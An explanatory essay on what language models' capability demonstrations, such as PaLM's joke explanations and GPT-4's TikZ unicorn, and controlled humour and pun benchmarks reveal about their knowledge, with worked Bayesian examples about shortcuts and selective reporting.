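# What capability demonstrations reveal about the knowledge and representations language models learn

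## How a performance becomes a claim about knowledge

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to what comes next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. They write working programs, explain jokes and draw pictures by writing code, and people who see this often conclude that the model has learned something about how puns work or what a horse looks like. Teachers and psychologists draw the same kind of conclusion about people from exam answers and puzzle solutions. Researchers dispute such conclusions about language models because a model can reach an answer in ways that nobody would expect of a person.

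### From a sentence to numbers and back

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's open-source tool for splitting text, one of OpenAI's encodings splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The ordinary words stay whole, each with the space before it attached, while the unusual name is split into three. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, and "red", "Red" and " red" can be three different tokens because of their spaces and capitals.

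A language model predicts the next token. Given the first four tokens, "tiktoken is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give 8% to " a", 5% to " great" and next to nothing to " Tuesday" (invented figures). To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Wolfram, in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, points out that always picking the most probable token tends to give flat and repetitive prose, so the program usually draws at random from these probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

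The idea of predicting text from the text before it is much older than large neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to the mathematicians Andrei Markov and Claude Shannon. Shannon's version was a look-up table of which character tends to follow the few before it. Such a table cannot cover long sequences of words because there are too many of them. Wolfram counts about 40,000 reasonably common English words, which make 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion triples, and the possible twenty-word sequences outnumber the particles in the universe. A language model therefore has to generalise from its training text to estimate probabilities for sequences nobody has written, and the dispute is over how it does so.

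Most of the training happens in a stage called pretraining. The model predicts each token in a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how the network computes, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The usual penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Raising the probability of " great" from 5% to 20% cuts the penalty from about 3.0 to 1.6 (in natural logarithms). No one has to mark the sentence as praise or explain that tiktoken is software.

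After pretraining, post-training makes the model follow instructions, hold conversations or solve set tasks. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. In post-training, the models imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally underwent reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training text at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Larger models go through the same two stages. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion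 parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens.

The division between pretraining and post-training affects how we should interpret a performance. If a chat assistant classifies "tiktoken is great!" as praise, it may rely on regularities in trillions of tokens of ordinary writing, or on a few thousand post-training examples of this exact task. The boundary is also blurry in practice. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token stage between the two, so even a model without post-training may have practised answering questions.

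Everything between a language model's input tokens and its output probabilities is numbers. The model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. The list has 768 entries in Calvin University's teaching notebook, *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, and 5,120 in the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, where 64 layers then revise it in turn. In Olmo 3, the six tokens of "tiktoken is great!" have six lists at every layer, or nearly two million numbers in total. The initial list for " great" is the same in any text, but the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so later lists for " great" can differ between "tiktoken is great!" and "tiktoken is not great!".

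The last token's list at the final layer, call it h, determines the prediction. The model applies what *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes as a linear projection: it multiplies h by a stored list of weights w for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

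P(token u comes next) = exp(w_u · h) / Σ_v exp(w_v · h), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Together, these lists are the model's internal activity. A pattern in them is a representation of something, such as the writer's approval, if it carries information about that thing and later computation can use that information. Showing that a pattern meets both conditions requires separate experiments.

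### Three claims about one answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether "tiktoken is great!" is praise or a complaint, and the model answers "praise". An observer might report that the model "understands praise", which could mean at least three different things.

The most modest claim is that the model can do the task: given short remarks about software, it sorts them correctly. This claim is about outputs, so testing it takes only more remarks. A bolder observer may mean that the model holds certain information, so that some pattern in those two million numbers varies with whether the writer approves of the software. Or the observer may mean that other tasks can use this information too. The pattern behind the answer "praise" would then also affect the model's prediction of how many stars the writer would give, its translation of the remark into French and its reply to the writer.

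These three claims can hold separately in a machine, but people often conflate them because they usually hold together in humans. A ten-line program that prints "praise" whenever it finds the word "great" labels many remarks correctly without keeping track of approval. A network could also contain a pattern that varies with approval while its answers depend on something else, or it could use the pattern only to sort remarks. Here, "knowledge" refers only to the most demanding of the three claims, that a model has information it can use across different tasks and wordings, and does not imply consciousness.

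### The step that carries the weight

The reasoning from a performance to knowledge has three steps:

1. The model did the task.
2. The task requires certain knowledge.
3. So the model has that knowledge.

If the first two steps are true, the third follows. Step 1 is normally easy to check, since anyone can read the transcript. Step 2 is a much stronger claim than it looks, because it is true only if every possible way of producing the answer involves the knowledge. The keyword program is a counterexample, since it answers "praise" for "tiktoken is great!" without that knowledge. This doesn't show that any particular model works like the keyword program, but it does mean that we can't tell from the answer "praise" alone whether the model keeps track of approval.

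When the subject is a person, background facts support step 2. Examiners know roughly how much people can memorise, how much they have read and which tricks they use, and they write exams accordingly. Little of this knowledge applies to a system trained on trillions of tokens, which may have included the exam.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make this argument about Centaur in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Centaur is a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its makers offered it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that many different internal organisations can produce the same outputs, and they call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like results. They also gave language models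 without Centaur's special training written information about one of the experiments, and in some cases these models matched the human choices about as well as Centaur did. This is modest evidence, since the comparison covered only 300 choices in one type of experiment, but a good match with human answers still doesn't establish how a model produced its own. The objection applies to claims about human-like mechanisms, not to every claim about knowledge. A model could keep track of a writer's approval by means quite unlike a human reader's and still have knowledge in the sense above.

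Much the same complaint applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes models that had done well on established tests of reasoning and language but struggled with tasks in invented languages. The paper rejects the objection that these tasks measure some other ability, arguing that abstraction sensitive to meaning is part of what people call reasoning. It blames the benchmarks, many of which do not clearly establish what success requires. This argument depends on a definition of reasoning that a critic could reject, but the critic would then have to repeat step 2 and explain what the older benchmarks were measuring.

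Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, and they have long faced it when testing for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines a test as having construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an alternative account, from the measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which validity depends on whether evidence adequately supports a particular interpretation of a score. The second account suits language models better, because the same transcript may be fairly good evidence that a model can sort remarks about software but almost no evidence that it keeps track of what writers feel.

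Step 2 as written is probably too strong for any task. A weaker claim is still defensible, namely that knowledge explains the success better than the available alternatives do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats attributing capacities to language models as this kind of inference to the best explanation. We can then calculate how much a given success favours one explanation over another.

### What one correct answer is worth

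The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are only two possible explanations of how a model sorts remarks into praise and complaints. Either it has the relevant knowledge and answers correctly 90% of the time, or it uses a shortcut, such as looking for words like "great", and answers correctly 60% of the time. Before the test, an observer considers the two explanations equally likely. The model then labels "tiktoken is great!" correctly.

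By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the knowledge is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

The observer's confidence has risen only from 50% to 60%, because a model using the shortcut would also have passed more often than not.

Now the observer alters the item so that the telltale word suggests the wrong answer, as in "tiktoken is hardly great!". Suppose the shortcut succeeds only 30% of the time on such items, worse than a coin toss because the alteration targets it, while a model with the knowledge still succeeds 90% of the time. A correct answer now puts the probability that the model has the knowledge at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The result depends on the ratio between the two success rates, which is 1.5 for the original item and 3 for the altered one.

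| Item (invented numbers) | Success with knowledge | Success with shortcut | Probability of knowledge after a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Altered against the shortcut | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Altered, and harder for everyone | 45% | 30% | 60% | 44% |

The bottom row shows that making a test harder makes it more informative only if the added difficulty affects a model using the shortcut more than a model with the knowledge. If the new wording is so convoluted that a model with the knowledge also fails more than half the time, the ratio drops back to 1.5, and a correct answer is no stronger evidence of knowledge than it was on the original item.

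Wrong answers are also evidence, and in the first two rows they are stronger evidence than correct ones. Even after a failure on the altered item, though, there is a one-in-eight chance that the model has the knowledge. *Deflating Deflationism* notes that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capacity when there are otherwise good grounds to attribute it, because competence (an underlying ability) does not always show in performance (what someone or something does on a given occasion).

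If the items are independent, five correct answers out of five on original remarks raise the observer's confidence to about 88%, and five out of five on altered ones raise it to over 99%. These figures depend heavily on there being only two possible explanations. A slightly better shortcut might look for "great" and also check for "not" or "hardly" in front of it. If it did as well as the knowledge on both kinds of remark, no number of correct answers would tell the two apart. Much of the skill in testing language models is thinking of rival explanations like this one before looking at the score. Here, the observer would have to think of the better shortcut and then write a remark that defeats it, such as "tiktoken is great if you never need the right number".

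For jokes and drawings, the evidence from outputs comes from published demonstrations and from controlled tests designed to separate rival explanations. Other work bears on whether there is information behind the outputs and what form it takes: theory about what predicting text teaches, experiments on transfer to new tasks, measurements and deliberate changes inside models, and comparisons between models.

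## Two published demonstrations: PaLM's joke explanations and GPT-4's unicorn

On 4 April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of the announcement was about scores. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 widely used English tests and solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt contained eight worked examples. They also claimed, without giving a score, that PaLM could explain "novel jokes not found on the web". The technology press put the jokes in its headlines. A year later, Microsoft researchers published a similar example, in which GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, wrote code that drew a unicorn.

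PaLM's joke explanations and GPT-4's unicorn are both demonstrations, meaning examples that researchers selected and published to show that a model can do a task. Newer models have long since surpassed PaLM and GPT-4, so neither example shows what models can do today. They are still worth examining because they helped change some prominent researchers' minds about language models.

### PaLM's jokes

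*PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways* (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the announcement, describes the prompts. Each began with a promise to explain some jokes, followed by two well-known jokes with explanations written by Google's researchers, and then a new joke for PaLM to explain. One of the well-known jokes was that kleptomaniacs always take things literally, and the other advised borrowing money from pessimists because they won't expect to get it back. Researchers call this a two-shot prompt. The two examples are part of the text that the model continues, and they don't change its parameters.

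The same two examples preceded every new joke, according to the caption reproduced in the online bibliography *‘PaLM’ directory*, and PaLM used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, so the researchers could not have generated several explanations of a joke and kept the best one. They also reported that they wrote the example prompts before seeing any output and did not change them afterwards.

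The PaLM researchers wrote the new jokes themselves, so the same jokes are unlikely to have appeared in PaLM's training data. But in a note that appears in The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022), they pointed out that the jokes "do share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay, humorous analogies and reversals of expectation.

In one of the jokes, the speaker should have started writing a paper at 5:00 PM but began playing with a new language model for ten minutes. Ten minutes later, "it's suddenly 9:30 PM!" PaLM explained that time flies when you're having fun, and that the person thought they had played for ten minutes when it was actually four and a half hours. A good explanation of this joke uses at least the following knowledge:

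- Writing a paper is work that people tend to put off, and playing with something new is a pleasant way to put it off.
- From 5:00 to 9:30 is four and a half hours, so "ten minutes later" can't be literally true.
- People lose track of time when they are absorbed in something. Ten minutes is how long it felt.
- The speaker is exaggerating to make fun of themselves, and doesn't have a broken clock.

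Some parts of PaLM's explanation are better evidence of this knowledge than others. The remark about time flying is a stock phrase that a model could attach to almost any story in which it gets late. The figure of four and a half hours is stronger evidence because it doesn't appear in the joke, so PaLM had to get it from the two clock times. The contrast between what the person thought and what happened is also more than a paraphrase. But the explanation never mentions that the speaker was avoiding work, and a model could subtract one time from another without any information about why people would laugh.

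Google used a different joke in its announcement. The Decoder's *Google PaLM* describes it as a comparison between a whale and the "pod" of computers that trains an AI system. A pod is a group of whales and also Google's name for a large cluster of its TPUs, the chips it trains models on. Explaining the joke requires knowing both meanings, and the second is rare outside the industry.

One of PaLM's explanations was partly wrong. In the joke, a researcher restarts a neural network from 10,000 random starting points, is accused of overfitting and concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished". A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, in this case the network's starting point. The accusation makes sense because one of 10,000 attempts is likely to look good by luck. PaLM's explanation identified the proverb about good deeds and defined a seed correctly, but it described a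 good seed as one that produces a good random number generator. It also left out overfitting, so it didn't explain the accusation.

The prompt also made the task easier by stating that each text was a joke, so PaLM never had to tell a joke from an ordinary remark. The University of Bern's *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* treats recognising what is funny and explaining why as different abilities.

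### The same jokes on GPT-3

The public couldn't use PaLM at the time, but anyone could copy the prompts from the paper. Soon after the announcement, a blogger gave the two examples and six of the new jokes to a version of GPT-3 and posted the first answer to each.

| Joke | PaLM's explanation | GPT-3's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes with a language model last until 9:30 PM | Time flies; it was really 4.5 hours | Procrastination and losing track of time |
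| A couple get excited about food, the doorbell and someone they saw five hours ago | They behave like dogs | Two people with different personalities get along |
| The speaker flies home the day after a stepfather's poetry reading | The speaker is avoiding the reading | The same, blamed on conflict between mothers and daughters |
| "No good seed goes unpunished" | A pun on a proverb, with a mistake about seeds | A training method gets stuck; no mention of the pun |
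| *War and Peace* holds no terrors after reviewing an intern's "CL" | Reviewing all that code was even more daunting | A CL is a cover letter, so the project was small |
| The difference between a zebra and an umbrella is that one is an animal and the other keeps off rain | An anti-joke: the listener expects a funny answer | Wordplay on umbrellas as protection |

PaLM did clearly better on four of the six jokes, and the other two are close. In its answer on the couple, GPT-3 also discussed a pessimist and an optimist, neither of whom is in the joke. The pessimist probably came from the example about borrowing money.

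Vice's *Google Is Teaching AI to Explain Your Jokes to You* singled out the zebra joke as an example of PaLM handling a joke designed to throw the listener off. This example may be the weakest evidence of the six. A question about the difference between two things, followed by a literal answer, is a familiar kind of anti-joke. PaLM's two-sentence explanation mentions neither zebras nor umbrellas and would fit any joke of this kind.

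The comparison also has faults. GPT-3 ran with different settings from PaLM, and on the zebra joke it gave no answer until the blogger added "Explanation:" to the prompt. Another joke uses "CL", short for "change list", Google's term for a set of changes to a program, so it may mostly have tested whether the training data contained Google jargon.

A less obvious problem is that Google chose the jokes. Suppose PaLM and GPT-3 each explain half of all jokes well, independently of each other. If Google prints six jokes that PaLM explained well and an outsider gives the same six to GPT-3, PaLM will score six out of six and GPT-3 about three, although the models are equally good. There is no evidence that Google chose its jokes this way, and the mistake about seeds suggests that it didn't print only flawless answers. But a reader who doesn't know how many jokes the researchers tried can't tell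 how much of PaLM's lead came from the choice of jokes.

### Hinton's criterion

In a May 2023 interview published as *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) asked Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, what had changed his view of the danger from AI. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's language models, said that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and that this had shocked him. He later gave his reasons on a podcast, Kantrowitz's *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. According to the extract in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, seeing why a joke is funny "had always been a criterion for me" of whether models really understand, because it requires understanding quite a lot.

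Hinton adopted his criterion before seeing the result, so he could not have picked jokes merely because PaLM happened to be good at them. That gives the criterion some weight, and his general claim is also hard to dispute, since nobody could understand the joke about the paper without knowing something about work, clocks and people. But Google published a written explanation, and Hinton's conclusion needs the further premise that a model can't write such an explanation without understanding the joke. This second step of the inference from performance to knowledge is especially doubtful here, because PaLM was trained on web pages, books and conversations that presumably include many explanations of jokes.

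Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in language technology, was also impressed but drew a more limited conclusion. In his 2022 newsletter *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP*, he wrote that he had not expected current models to be able to explain jokes and had thought that detecting sarcasm and irony was far out of reach. But he called the examples "anecdotal evidence" and said the field might need more robust benchmarks. His reading seems better because the examples gave good reason to drop the belief that models couldn't do such things, but were a poor basis for estimating how well they did them.

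### A unicorn made of coordinates

In 2022, a group of researchers at Microsoft, which had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI, received an early copy of GPT-4 under non-disclosure agreements. Fourteen of them later described their experiments in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). Several also told the story in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio show *This American Life*.

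Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they tried to invent tasks that nobody would have put online. In one, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. An older version of ChatGPT suggested putting the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on them. Bubeck then woke up one night wondering whether GPT-4 could draw.

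The copy he was using produced only text, but there are languages for describing pictures in text. One is TikZ, which scientists use for figures in their papers. TikZ code lists shapes and coordinates, and a separate program turns the list into an image. The body, head and horn of a very crude unicorn could look like this (an invented example):

```
\draw (0,0) ellipse (2 and 1);
\draw (2.5,1.5) ellipse (0.7 and 0.5);
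\draw (2.4,2) -- (2.5,2.8) -- (2.6,2) -- cycle;
```

The first line draws the body, an oval centred on the point (0,0). The second draws a smaller oval for the head, centred at height 1.5 and reaching 0.5 above that, so its top is at height 2. The third draws a triangle whose base is also at height 2, so the horn sits on the head. A language model writes these lines token by token without seeing the picture. If it wrote 12 instead of each 2 in the last line's heights, the horn would float far above the animal.

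Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ and ran the code. The result had an oval body, four rectangular legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head and a small yellow triangle on top. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised a pink unicorn. Her suspicion was reasonable because researchers use TikZ in scientific papers, so GPT-4's training data probably contained plenty of TikZ code, although Bubeck had chosen TikZ because he thought it obscure.

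For a better test, the researchers then deleted the horn from the code and turned the unicorn to face the other way. In a new session, they gave GPT-4 the altered code, told it that this was a unicorn without a horn, and asked it to add the horn. GPT-4 put the horn on the head.

In the invented code above, turning the animal round moves the centre of the head from 2.5 to −2.5 on the horizontal axis. A model that had memorised the original line of code for the horn would draw it at 2.5, in empty space behind the rump. To place the horn correctly, the model has to use the head's coordinates in the code it was given. The horn test is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of Kamar's suspicion, that GPT-4 was reproducing a whole memorised drawing.

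GPT-4's placement of the horn is weaker evidence that it had, as Bubeck put it on This American Life, a "very real" understanding of what a unicorn is. Programmers often label the parts of a drawing in their code. If the code still had a label such as "head", GPT-4 could have used the coordinates next to it to place a triangle just above. Kamar remembers stripping down the code, which may mean that they removed any labels. Even then, a rule as simple as "put the horn on top of the small oval that sits highest" would have worked for this unicorn. A model using that rule has some usable information about where heads usually are, but it might fail on a unicorn lying down or grazing.

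*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* also contains unicorns that GPT-4 drew at several points during its development. The later ones are more detailed, which suggests that training improved the drawings. But GPT-4's tokens are chosen randomly, so the same version of the model can draw a good unicorn on one request and a bad one on the next. One picture from each point isn't enough to tell whether the model improved or the later drawings were lucky.

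The researchers concluded that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to handle as wide a range of problems as people can. But Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, would not say that it truly understood. The group had seen GPT-4 play tic-tac-toe terribly, get basic arithmetic wrong and confidently place a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport. Publishing only those examples could have made the same model look hopeless.

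Outsiders could hardly check any of this. OpenAI did not disclose how it had assembled GPT-4's training data, so they could not search the data for unicorns. The early copy was never public, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the public model's behaviour had changed since its release. Drawings from the public version therefore could not confirm or refute the Microsoft account. Readers also could not tell how many drawings the researchers had requested in total. If a model draws a recognisable unicorn only one time in ten, it has about a 65% chance of drawing at least one over ten attempts.

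### What selection does to the evidence

How much a set of good examples shows about a model's ability depends heavily on the number of attempts behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model explains 30% of new jokes well. If its developers write 20 jokes and print only the good explanations, they will have six on average, enough to fill a page. With a model that succeeds only 10% of the time, they would need about 60 jokes to fill the same page.

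Now suppose a reader sees six good explanations and wants to know whether they came from this 30% model or from one that succeeds 90% of the time. The reader considers both equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule gives very different answers depending on what happened before publication:

| How the six explanations came about (invented numbers) | Chance with the 90% model | Chance with the 30% model | Probability that it is the 90% model |
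|---|---|---|---|
| The developers tried six jokes, and all six worked | 53% | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| They tried 20 and printed six that worked | Nearly 100% | 58% | 63% |
| They tried 40 and printed six that worked | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% |

The printed page is the same in all three cases, but it almost settles the question in the top row, while in the bottom row the reader learns almost nothing from it. This can happen without dishonesty, because the developers in the bottom row may have said openly that they were showing examples of what the model could do.

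Google's researchers guarded against some kinds of selection by using greedy decoding, which ruled out repeated attempts at the same prompt, and by fixing the two examples in advance. Neither precaution shows how many new jokes they tried. They could have prevented this problem by writing a list of jokes, running all of them, and publishing every answer and the total.

Selection matters much less when the question is whether a model can produce an output at all. One good explanation of a joke that isn't on the web is enough to show that a language model can explain such a joke, even if many unpublished attempts failed. In 2022 it was worth knowing that these outputs were possible. Ruder had not expected the joke explanations, and Kamar's first response to the unicorn was to ask how a model that takes in and produces text could create images.

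Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of Hinton's claims, annotated the transcript of one of Hinton's television interviews in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He wrote that the interview should have dealt with reliability and mimicry, two issues that demonstrations leave open. Reliability is how often a model succeeds, and researchers can measure it by giving a model many items and counting the failures. Later joke benchmarks do this, including the one in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), which ranges from puns to topical jokes. Others have built similar tests for drawing.

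A high success rate alone doesn't show whether a model is mimicking, because mimicry concerns how the model reaches its answer. Ronen Eldan, another of the Microsoft researchers, illustrated the difficulty with a story about his wife, who is a psychologist. When a mathematician they met in the street described his research, she replied that he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She was exactly right, and the man took her for a mathematician. He would have had to ask a few more questions, ones she couldn't answer with a borrowed phrase, to find out that she wasn't.

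## Controlled tests of joke explanation

Controlled tests of joke explanation give language models hundreds of jokes. Some tests also include sentences that only look like jokes, to detect models that rely on shortcuts.

### Cartoons from *The New Yorker*

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption. Readers send in captions and the editors choose three finalists. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned 14 years of these contests into three tasks, and later added results for the GPT-4 of May 2023. One cartoon shows enormous mugs, and its winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A model had to do the following:

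- **Matching:** pick the right caption from five, where the other four were finalists for other cartoons.
- **Ranking:** tell a finalist from a less successful caption for the same cartoon.
- **Explanation:** write a few sentences on why the caption is funny. Three crowd workers then compared this text with a researcher's explanation, without knowing which was which.

GPT-4 worked from written descriptions of the cartoons instead of the images.

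| Percentage correct | Matching | Ranking, crowd's favourites | Ranking, editors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| A trained model that saw only the captions | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4, with descriptions and five examples | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Three people, with the cartoons | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

The control in the second row is a model given no information about the cartoon. It did no better than guessing on the matching task, so GPT-4 must have got its 84.5% by relating captions to scenes. But on the editors' choices, the control did as well as the three people, so GPT-4's small lead over people there is little evidence that it understood the cartoons.

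In the explanation task, the crowd workers preferred the researcher's text to GPT-4's in 67.7% of pairs. They preferred GPT-4's text to GPT-3's in 93%, a large improvement in a short time. All three workers preferred the researcher's text on 39 of the 130 cartoons, and GPT-4 had usually misread the scene in these. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a man in a cave and say they aren't fans of modern architecture. GPT-4 thought the hole, not the cave, was the modern architecture. On the eight cartoons where all three workers preferred GPT-4's text, the two texts mostly made the same point in different styles.

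The comparison gave each side an advantage. GPT-4 received descriptions that included what was unusual in the scene, which is often much of what makes the joke funny. A single researcher wrote most of the human explanations and skipped any joke they didn't understand, while GPT-4 had to explain every joke it was given. Researchers still use the task. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the explanations from 1 to 5, using a human explanation as a guide.

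### Six hundred jokes of four kinds

A cartoon caption can depend on wordplay, common sense and current events all at once, so a bad explanation doesn't reveal which of them caused the trouble. Loakman and colleagues separated them. They collected 150 jokes of each of four kinds:

- **Same-spelling puns** use two meanings of one word, such as "croaked" for speaking hoarsely and for dying.
- **Sound puns** use two words that sound alike. Someone who has swallowed food colouring feels they have "dyed a little inside".
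- **Non-topical jokes** from the website Reddit need only common sense. The answer to what you call a book club that has spent years on one book is "Church."
- **Topical jokes**, also from Reddit, need facts about particular people or events. New Teslas don't come with a new car smell but with "an Elon Musk".

The eight models, from 2024 and early 2025, were the larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, plus two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Each model wrote an explanation of about 100 words for each of the 600 jokes, without seeing any examples first, for a total of 4,800 explanations.

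Each explanation received two scores from 0 to 5, one for accuracy (whether its claims were correct) and one for completeness (whether it covered everything that makes the joke work). An explanation that only identifies "dyed" as a pun could score 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness. PaLM's explanation of the seed joke, which left out overfitting, would have lost points on both. Loakman and colleagues called an explanation "good" if it scored at least 4 on each.

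GPT-4o did best, but no model reliably gave good explanations for all four kinds of joke. Explanations generally scored lower on completeness than on accuracy, so the models left something out more often than they made something up.

A regression estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The larger version of a model had about 5.5 times the odds of giving a good explanation (the coefficient was 1.707, and e^1.707 ≈ 5.5). If the smaller version explained half of a set of jokes well, the larger one would explain about 85% of them well. Sound puns seem to be the baseline for the four kinds of joke. If a model explained half of the sound puns well, the coefficients imply that it would do so for about 64% of same-spelling puns, 37% of non-topical jokes and 36% of topical ones.

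The last two figures are almost the same. Loakman and colleagues had predicted that topical jokes would be the hardest and concluded that they were, but the regression better supports a simpler division, in which puns are easier than jokes from Reddit. Most earlier research used only puns, so it may have made models look better at humour in general than they were.

One author, a trained linguist, marked all 4,800 explanations, which took about 40 hours. Two students marked 320 of them again. When the marks were converted to "good" or "poor", the students agreed with the main rater about 80% of the time. That agreement is high enough for comparing kinds of joke, but too low for ranking two models with similar scores. The study didn't have people write explanations under the same conditions, so GPT-4o's success rate can't be compared with a human one.

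### Facts that the joke leaves out

A listener may need a lot of background knowledge to understand a topical joke. In 2018, teenagers dared one another to eat Tide Pods, which are capsules of laundry detergent. One joke, which doesn't mention the dare, is that this new market for teenage snacks earned Tide enough to advertise at the Super Bowl, where advertisements are notoriously expensive.

Loakman and colleagues printed the explanations from six of the models. The large versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all mentioned the dare. None of the small versions explained the joke properly. GPT-4o Mini suggested that sales had risen because teenagers are messy eaters, which is plausible without knowledge of the craze. The other two attributed the humour to absurdity.

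All the jokes from Reddit were posted between 2008 and 2019, and every model's training data ran to at least 2023, so the small models' training data probably covered the Tide Pod craze. These models may not have retained it, since a model with fewer parameters has less room for facts that appear rarely, or they may have retained it but failed to connect it with the joke. Asking each model directly what the Tide Pod Challenge was would help distinguish these possibilities. If GPT-4o Mini could describe the craze, its explanation about messy eaters would be a failure to use a fact, and the joke would have tested more than memory.

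### Why sound is harder than spelling

"Dyed" and "died" sound identical, but to a language model they are different tokens, and nothing in the tokens shows that they sound alike. The model has to learn this indirectly from rhymes, misspellings, pronunciation guides and puns. Both meanings of "croaked", by contrast, share one spelling, and ordinary text contains plenty of examples of each.

This would explain a mistake that Loakman and colleagues noticed often in explanations of sound puns, where a model claimed that two words sounded similar when they hardly did. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, measured the same problem. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a pun and its pun word and asked for the other word that the pun brings to mind. They then wrote both words in phonetic symbols and calculated

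similarity = 1 − (symbols to change, add or remove) / (symbols in the longer word).

"Dyed" and "died" score 1. If a model answered "stained" instead, which fits the meaning but not the sound, the score would be about 0.33. Many of Qwen's wrong answers had low scores, so it often chose a word that suited the sentence without matching the sound.

Su and colleagues then gave small models a list of similar-sounding words from a pronunciation dictionary, and the models' scores rose. The rise is consistent with the models having lacked information about sound, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because choosing a word from a list is easier than thinking of one. Also, as the method is described, the models received the list only for puns they had already got wrong, so the second attempt could hardly lower their scores.

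Spelling can't fully account for models' difficulty with puns. *Words at Play* (2026) tested models that take recorded speech as input, and these models also did markedly better when a pun's two words sounded exactly the same than when they sounded only similar. An exact match leaves few candidates, while a four-letter English word has on average about ten near neighbours in sound, and the model has to find the one that fits.

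### How to ruin a pun

All the tests so far used real jokes, and a model can do well on those by assuming there is a joke and looking for it. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) added sentences that look like puns but aren't.

They describe a pun as four parts: a pun word, an alternative word, and a meaning for each. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", the pun word is "dragon", a mythical beast, and the alternative is "drag on", to go on too long. "Fairy tales" supports the first meaning, and "long" and "have a tendency to" support the second. The pun fails if the two words no longer sound alike or if nothing in the sentence supports one of the meanings.

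Existing collections turned out to be full of clues that have nothing to do with these four parts. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained a simple statistical model to separate puns from other sentences by their short phrases, and from the phrases it relied on most they picked out six patterns:

- "Old … never die, they just …"
- "… said Tom", followed by a punning adverb
- "When the …"
- "She was only a …'s daughter, but …"
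- "Doctor, Doctor …"
- "I used to … but …"

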